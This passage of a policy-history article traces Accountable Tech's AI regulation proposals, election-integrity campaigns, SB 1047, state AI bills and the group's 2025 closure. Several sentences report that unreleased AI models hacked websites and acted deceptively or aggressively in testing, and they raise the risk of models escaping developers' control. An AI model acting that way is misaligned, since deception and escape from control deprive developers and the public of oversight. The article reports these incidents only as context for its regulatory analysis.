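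A reader can reconcile the two passages. If the companies believe their own warnings, they have little ground for resisting strict rules, and if they don't, the warnings are no reason to give them more time. But the groups never made this argument explicitly, and it matters whether the danger is real, because that affects what a company should test for. The yearly assessments cover civil rights and privacy. The groups described no test for whether a model might escape its developers' control, and no level of ability at which a company should stop training. Their programme therefore looks incomplete to anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously. Dismissing that risk, however, removes one reason for regulating chatbots as strictly as medicines.

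Events in 2026 made control a more practical concern. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that unreleased models had hacked websites or acted deceptively or aggressively in testing. A check just before release comes too late for such cases. The groups had wanted companies to show that they were following the law at every stage of development, which suits these cases better, but they had not said what a developer should do about a model that breaks out of a test.

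The groups took drug regulation as their model. A drug company tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, gets permission for human trials, runs three phases of them and then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By the groups' figures, about one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval. The FDA keeps monitoring a drug on the market, and the company must apply again before making significant changes. The groups admired that a drug company has to produce the evidence, knowing that it may never get to sell the product.

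The groups added that this was "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'", and that AI rules would have to be faster and more flexible. Winters told CyberScoop that the groups were not endorsing a new regulator. But they did not say who would approve products, which left a gap in the plan, since the FTC had no general power to approve products before sale. Asking for a new agency would also have been awkward, because the groups had called the industry's own request for one a delaying tactic.

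### Cost, innovation and the difficulty of proof

The published objections to rules of this kind apply to the Zero Trust framework, though most were not aimed at it. The most common is that regulation slows innovation. In September 2023 Fortune (2023) described technology executives raising their hands for regulation in a meeting with senators, followed by "a chorus of takes" from the industry that it would stifle innovation and weaken the US against China. Lehrich and his allies would have seen this as the same duplicity they had complained about in August. That is a fair reply to the companies, but an economist with no financial stake in AI could make the same objection.

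The argument about small companies is harder to dismiss. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, asked a House committee to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats. He was objecting to a wave of separate bills, so a single federal framework would address part of his complaint. Brookings' *The global AI race* estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act will cost about €400,000 per company and cites a projection that the law will cut AI investment in Europe by 20 percent over five years. Both numbers are forecasts, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because a large company can absorb a fixed cost that could put a small one out of business.

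The groups answered that simple prohibitions are cheap to follow and that complicated audit regimes are what hurt small businesses. That argument works for the second principle, because a start-up can cheaply comply with a ban on selling emotion-recognition software, but not for the third, under which the start-up would have to test, document and wait for approval. The groups would have fitted each company's duties to its role in the supply chain, but they proposed no exemption for small developers. The comparison with drug companies does not help their case, because, as they wrote, drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on research and development.

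Safety is also harder to prove for a chatbot than for a drug. A drug trial tests one compound for a stated purpose in chosen patients, while people use a chatbot for nearly anything, and no set of tests can cover everything they might ask. *AI Regulation*, a law article from Stanford, warns that disclosure rules may demand information that nobody can collect, and that agencies need technical expertise to check what they receive. The groups asked for less than their slogan implied. A company would have to account for the harms it could reasonably foresee, which is possible, unlike proving that its chatbot could never hurt anyone. But this standard relies more on regulators' judgment, which makes their lack of expertise a bigger problem.

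Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, agreed with Lehrich that self-regulation leaves AI companies unaccountable, but thought governments lacked the knowledge to write good technical rules. They proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark worked at Anthropic, both AI developers. The Zero Trust groups rejected any system that "outsources key aspects of the process to industry", and a private regulator that depends on AI companies for its income could well end up too close to them. The groups had no comparable plan for giving public agencies the expertise they lacked.

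### Democracy by Design

On 27 September 2023, seven weeks after declaring that self-regulation would fail, Accountable Tech asked companies for voluntary measures. With nine other organisations, including Common Cause and the Center for Democracy and Technology, it published *Democracy by Design*, a set of recommendations to platforms for the elections due in more than 50 countries in 2024. Lehrich said in Accountable Tech's *Leading Civil Society Groups Introduce Election Integrity Framework for Online Platforms* (2023) that "we sincerely hope industry leaders will utilize this roadmap". The most likely reason for the change is that, as with the 2020 Roadmap, Congress would not act in time.

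The coalition called its plan "content-agnostic", meaning that most of the measures depended on how a post spread rather than on its content. One was a circuit breaker, an idea from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. When a post began to spread unusually quickly, software would flag it, stop the recommendation algorithm from promoting it for a while, and show a notice to people who opened or shared it. Another measure was to remove the share button after a post had passed through several rounds of sharing. Accountable Tech's *Democracy by Design* (2023) cites internal research at Meta, Facebook's parent company, which found that users were four times as likely to see falsehoods in a reshare of a reshare as in the News Feed generally.

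This plan was better than the 2020 Roadmap. It kept the strike system but dropped preclearance, so no reviewer would hold back an official's statement on election night. A circuit breaker acts after publication, but it also has a drawback, because it slows fast-spreading posts whether they are false or urgent and accurate.

The sections on AI were less neutral about content. Platforms would ban AI-made or manipulated media that falsely showed election irregularities, such as ballots being burned, or that fraudulently misrepresented what a public figure had said or done. In earlier elections, researchers could often trace a misleading picture to its source with a reverse image search, but a newly generated image may have no earlier source. The concern was reasonable, but someone at the platform would still have to decide what was false.

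Two other AI proposals avoided that problem because neither would require anyone to judge whether an advertisement is true. One would require advertisers to disclose AI-generated images, video or audio in political advertisements. The other would bar them from using AI and personal data to generate a different political message for each voter.

Lehrich's other comments from this period were mostly about X, formerly Twitter. In Accountable Tech's *X Fires Its Election Team Before a Huge Election Year* (2023), he said that Elon Musk "continues to tip the scales in the wrong direction". In Accountable Tech's *Democratic Hopefuls Spending Big on X Political Ads* (2023), he predicted that X would keep shaping political discussion for as long as reporters preferred it. Neither quotation mentions AI. Lehrich seems to have thought that AI-made misinformation added to the problem of the platforms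 but did not replace it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) took a similar view in February 2024, judging that the leading technological threat to that year's elections was the spread of false, hateful and violent content on social media, ahead of its creation with AI.

The platforms did not adopt the whole plan. In a later fundraising email, Gill promised to "creatively call out platforms for failing to meet these baseline recommendations".

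### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

Lehrich's complaint about Congress still held in June 2026, when Axios' *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy* (2026) noted Congress's long history of failing to regulate technology and judged that AI was "on track to be no different". By September, senators were discussing something close to the framework's third principle. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

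The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 1 October, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it. Congress had not separated cloud providers from AI products either.

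On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an accord on what Trump called "self-policing". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that it is not legally enforceable. The accord relies on the kinds of audit that the Zero Trust groups singled out for criticism in 2023.

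The first principle, enforcing existing law, has been used most visibly. The day after the signing, the FTC said it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over risks to consumers. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called this the first major US regulatory action since reports of AI systems going rogue. The inquiry had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

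On 14 October the agency sent each of the two companies a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It was using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which could allow it to act against a company for telling customers that its product was safer than the company knew it to be, even though no law sets a safety standard for AI. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

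No available evidence connects the investigation to the Zero Trust framework. The FTC was applying consumer law to AI before the framework existed, and the AI Now Institute edition, *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), links to the FTC's February 2023 guidance on exaggerated claims about AI. The investigation also leaves the burden of proof with the government, which the groups did not want.

Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, and that Anthropic warned investors the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

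## Gill's leadership, the group's AI campaigns and its closure, 2024 to 2026

Accountable Tech hired more staff in 2023, the year it published the Zero Trust framework. The Washington Post reported five new hires that May, in an item that Accountable Tech reproduced. Robbie Dornbush, who had worked for the White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre, became chief of staff, and Bianca Recto came from the media start-up More Perfect Union to run communications. Nash Alam and Alison Rice became campaign managers, with Rice responsible for youth work, and Alyssa Sanchez became operations manager.

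Lehrich was still speaking for the group then. An item from that month in Accountable Tech's *Newsroom*, a list of its statements and press coverage, calls him "co-founder and senior advisor". He last appears there on 27 December 2023, in a story about misinformation and the coming election, where he said Twitter had gone from being among the "most responsible" platforms to the opposite extreme. The items from January 2024 to July 2025 quote Gill and the staff. Accountable Tech's *About Our Leadership* page, still online in June 2026, names Gill, Dornbush, Rice and the digital director, Kenya Juarez, but not Lehrich. No available source gives a date or reason for a departure.

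The group's argument about AI changed little at first, because Gill had been making it too. In May 2023 Gill asked in Fast Company whether Sam Altman was "the new Mark Zuckerberg" and urged Congress to scrutinise him instead of holding a dinner in his honour. In January 2024 Gill told NPR that AI was "mostly just turbocharging existing efforts" to spread disinformation, which was close to Lehrich's view.

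Gill was more openly partisan. In August 2024 the group published a memo praising Kamala Harris's record on technology companies. In January 2025 Gill wrote an essay for Tech Policy Press urging "Democrats and others who oppose MAGA politics" to recognise an alliance between the far right and Big Tech. When Meta ended its US fact-checking programme that month, Gill called the decision "a gift to Donald Trump and extremists around the world", and at least ten outlets repeated the line. The group had called itself "nonpartisan" in 2020, and by then the description was even less accurate.

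Lehrich said in September 2023 that AI was "sucking up all of the oxygen" in Washington, but it never dominated Accountable Tech's own work. The group issued about 50 statements between January 2024 and July 2025, and roughly a fifth of them concerned AI. About twice as many concerned children's safety online, including state "kids codes" in Maryland and Vermont and the federal Kids Online Safety Act.

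### The study of political posts on Instagram

The group also continued to campaign against Meta. In February 2024, Meta announced that Instagram would stop recommending political posts from accounts a user did not follow, unless the user opted in. Accountable Tech and GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, organised a letter in which more than 200 creators asked Meta to apply the limit only to users who requested it. Accountable Tech then tried to measure the policy's effects.

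Accountable Tech's *Meta’s Political Content Limit Causes Steep Drop in Reach for Accounts* (2024) covers five Instagram accounts, belonging to Hillary Clinton, GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign, the media company Feminist, and Field Team 6, which registers Democratic voters. Together they had almost 13.5 million followers. Instagram shows detailed figures only to an account's owner, and only for the previous three months, so the owners supplied weekly totals for the 11 weeks from 8 March to 24 May. The researchers calculated each account's average reach per item, counting posts, stories and reels (short videos).

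They then fitted a trend line to each account's figures and expressed its slope as a percentage of the first week's average. Across the five accounts, the lines fell by 6.5 percent of that average each week, or 65 percent over ten weeks, the number that appeared in the headlines. That number comes from the slope of the lines, not from a direct comparison of the first week with the last.

The figures are reasonable evidence that these accounts reached fewer people per item as the spring went on, but much weaker evidence that Meta's policy caused the decline. Meta reportedly began applying the policy in the week of 18 March, so the data include little more than a week from before the change. The researchers also had no non-political accounts for comparison. Even with no change in the algorithm, an account's average would have fallen if it published more stories and its stories reached fewer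 people than its posts. A Meta spokesperson said that other factors might explain the drop and that reach commonly rises and falls (Clanton, 2024, *Progressive Instagram accounts saw 65% less reach after Meta curbed political content*).

Accountable Tech sought participants on both sides of politics, but only left-leaning accounts volunteered. The study therefore cannot show whether conservative accounts lost as much, or whether the policy favoured anyone.

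The complaint was also awkward because in 2020 the group had asked Facebook and Twitter to switch off algorithmic curation before the election, which would have reduced the reach of political posts too. But that measure would have been temporary and applied to every subject, while Meta singled out posts about "laws, elections, or social topics". Creators feared that such a loose category would include climate change and LGBTQ rights.

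### Election deepfakes and Schumer's roadmap

On 16 February 2024 twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord to work towards identifying and labelling deceptive AI-generated election content. "We needed labels on AI content yesterday", Gill replied in an Accountable Tech statement (2024). Gill wanted a strong standard for provenance, the record of where a picture, video or recording came from, so that every AI-made item would carry a clear label. The Zero Trust groups had asked for a law requiring common standards of this kind, but the accord left the work to the companies.

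Labels help only when they are applied, which did not always happen. By October, the group's collected examples included a doctored video of Harris that Elon Musk reposted on X and an advertisement from Senator Mike Braun that at first lacked a required disclosure. Legal bans also had problems. That month, a federal judge paused a California law against distributing deepfakes of candidates close to an election.

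Congress offered less than the group wanted. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published a roadmap for AI policy after a year of closed-door "Insight Forums". It set out priorities for legislation but placed no duties on companies. In its response, Accountable Tech (2024) quoted Gill calling the forums "a dream scenario for the tech industry". She thought the roadmap was concrete about what companies wanted and vague about inequality, the coming elections and AI's demand for energy. By late summer the group was campaigning for a bill aimed at a different danger, that someone would use a powerful model to carry out a mass attack.

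### SB 1047

The bill was California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required companies to safety-test models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). It was meant to prevent "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. It would have done this by imposing a form of liability on developers (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

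Accountable Tech stressed two of SB 1047's requirements, safety testing before release and outside audits, both of which had counterparts in the Zero Trust framework. The framework had no equivalent of the bill's cost threshold, which exempted cheaper models and so met much of the objection that the 2023 proposals would burden start-ups. The bill also addressed catastrophic harm, while the framework's yearly assessments had covered civil rights and privacy. But it had none of the framework's limits on personal data or its bans on uses such as emotion recognition, and it would not have separated cloud providers from AI products.

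This was a change of emphasis for a group that in 2023 had accused industry leaders of playing up the threat of extinction. Kaili Lambe, its policy and advocacy director, now told The Hill that the bill set safeguards for "some of the biggest and scariest unknown potential uses of AI". When OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to let the government evaluate their models, Gill welcomed the insight this would give regulators but said the companies had to keep their promises.

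According to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, an appeal by the bill's supporters, backers of the bill made more than 4,000 calls to Governor Gavin Newsom's office in September, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition that Accountable Tech sponsored. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In a statement from Accountable Tech (2024), Gill called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". The group's reaction, as quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), also listed existing threats to democracy, civil rights and the environment, followed by an "unknown potential for other catastrophic harms".

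Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Calling the veto a giveaway does not answer that objection. It would have been better to argue that compulsory testing is one of the main ways to get the evidence he wanted.

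The AI industry was also divided over the bill. Meta, OpenAI and Google opposed it, as did some people outside those companies, while Anthropic judged it good on balance and Musk, who owned an AI company, praised it.

### From the White House to the states

Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Gill said in a statement from Accountable Tech (2025) that the order had required developers to test for and report the cyber and physical security threats their models posed, and had protected people from AI fraud, unsafe medical tools and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. "With this order gone, these protections disappear," Gill wrote. That is truer of the reporting duties than of the protections against discrimination, since the Zero Trust groups had themselves argued that existing civil rights law applied to decisions made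 by software.

Gill asked Congress for a law covering AI that affects people's rights and "dual-use" models, which have legitimate uses but can also help someone do serious harm. The request combined the concerns behind the 2023 framework with those behind SB 1047.

State legislatures were more promising. In October 2023 Aditi Ramesh, then the group's policy manager, had hoped for a "domino effect" in which state laws would push Congress to act. On 12 June 2025 New York's Senate passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025), the bill's Senate author, compared AI without safeguards to a car with no seatbelts or airbags.

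New York's RAISE Act would require large developers to adopt safety and security protocols before releasing a model, review them every year and disclose safety incidents, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* reports that the bill at that stage covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or exceeded a set amount of computing power. The bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Accountable Tech (2025) praised the bill on 20 June and urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it.

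Hochul signed the act in December 2025, four months after Accountable Tech announced it was closing. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an allied advocacy group, welcomed it as a "rebuke to Big Tech's influence in the Trump White House". But Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology companies, was also pleased, because the signed act largely matched California's AI law and so left companies with fewer different rules to follow.

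While the New York bill was moving forward, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation. Accountable Tech (2025) told its followers on 13 May to call their representatives. In June it launched a petition against the ban with Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public Citizen, two other advocacy groups. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

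In a statement from Accountable Tech (2025), Gill called the vote "a critical victory for tech safety" and said the group had joined dozens of organisations in prompting thousands of calls and messages to senators. Nobody can isolate one group's influence on so lopsided a vote. Gill mainly argued that Congress had not passed even basic safeguards and should not stop states from protecting their residents. This is a good reason to keep state rules until something replaces them, but it does not remove the cost of complying with many different laws, which a strategy of passing bills state by state was likely to increase.

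The Senate draft under discussion in September 2026 would again have overridden state AI laws. Meanwhile, states kept working on their own rules. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that month that OpenAI had hired three people to work on state policy as both parties stepped up efforts to regulate AI.

### The closure

On 14 August 2025 Accountable Tech announced on Bluesky that it had decided to "wind down operations" after five years. The post gave no reason. The group has no financial returns of its own, so outsiders cannot check whether it had run short of money.

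On 22 August the group introduced its followers to Design It For Us, a youth-led organisation that campaigns for safer social media. Zamaan Qureshi had joined Accountable Tech's staff in July 2024 while remaining a co-chair of the youth group. In May 2025 five of the youth group's members had tested Instagram's teen accounts for Accountable Tech, and all five saw content that Meta's guidelines prohibited.

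Accountable Tech posted its last thread on 28 August, writing that "the fight continues with our partner". In the thread, the group mentioned no transfer of money, staff or campaigns and named no successor for its work on AI. The AI industry's political spending was growing at the time. Two days earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported on a new super PAC backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The new super PAC hoped to repeat the success of a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent $10 million against one Senate candidate in California.

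No reliable source shows what either founder has done since the closure. Gill's last dated statement for the group is about the Senate vote of 1 July 2025. Their undated Tech Policy Press biographies still describe Gill as executive director and Lehrich as a co-founder, and list no later job for either.
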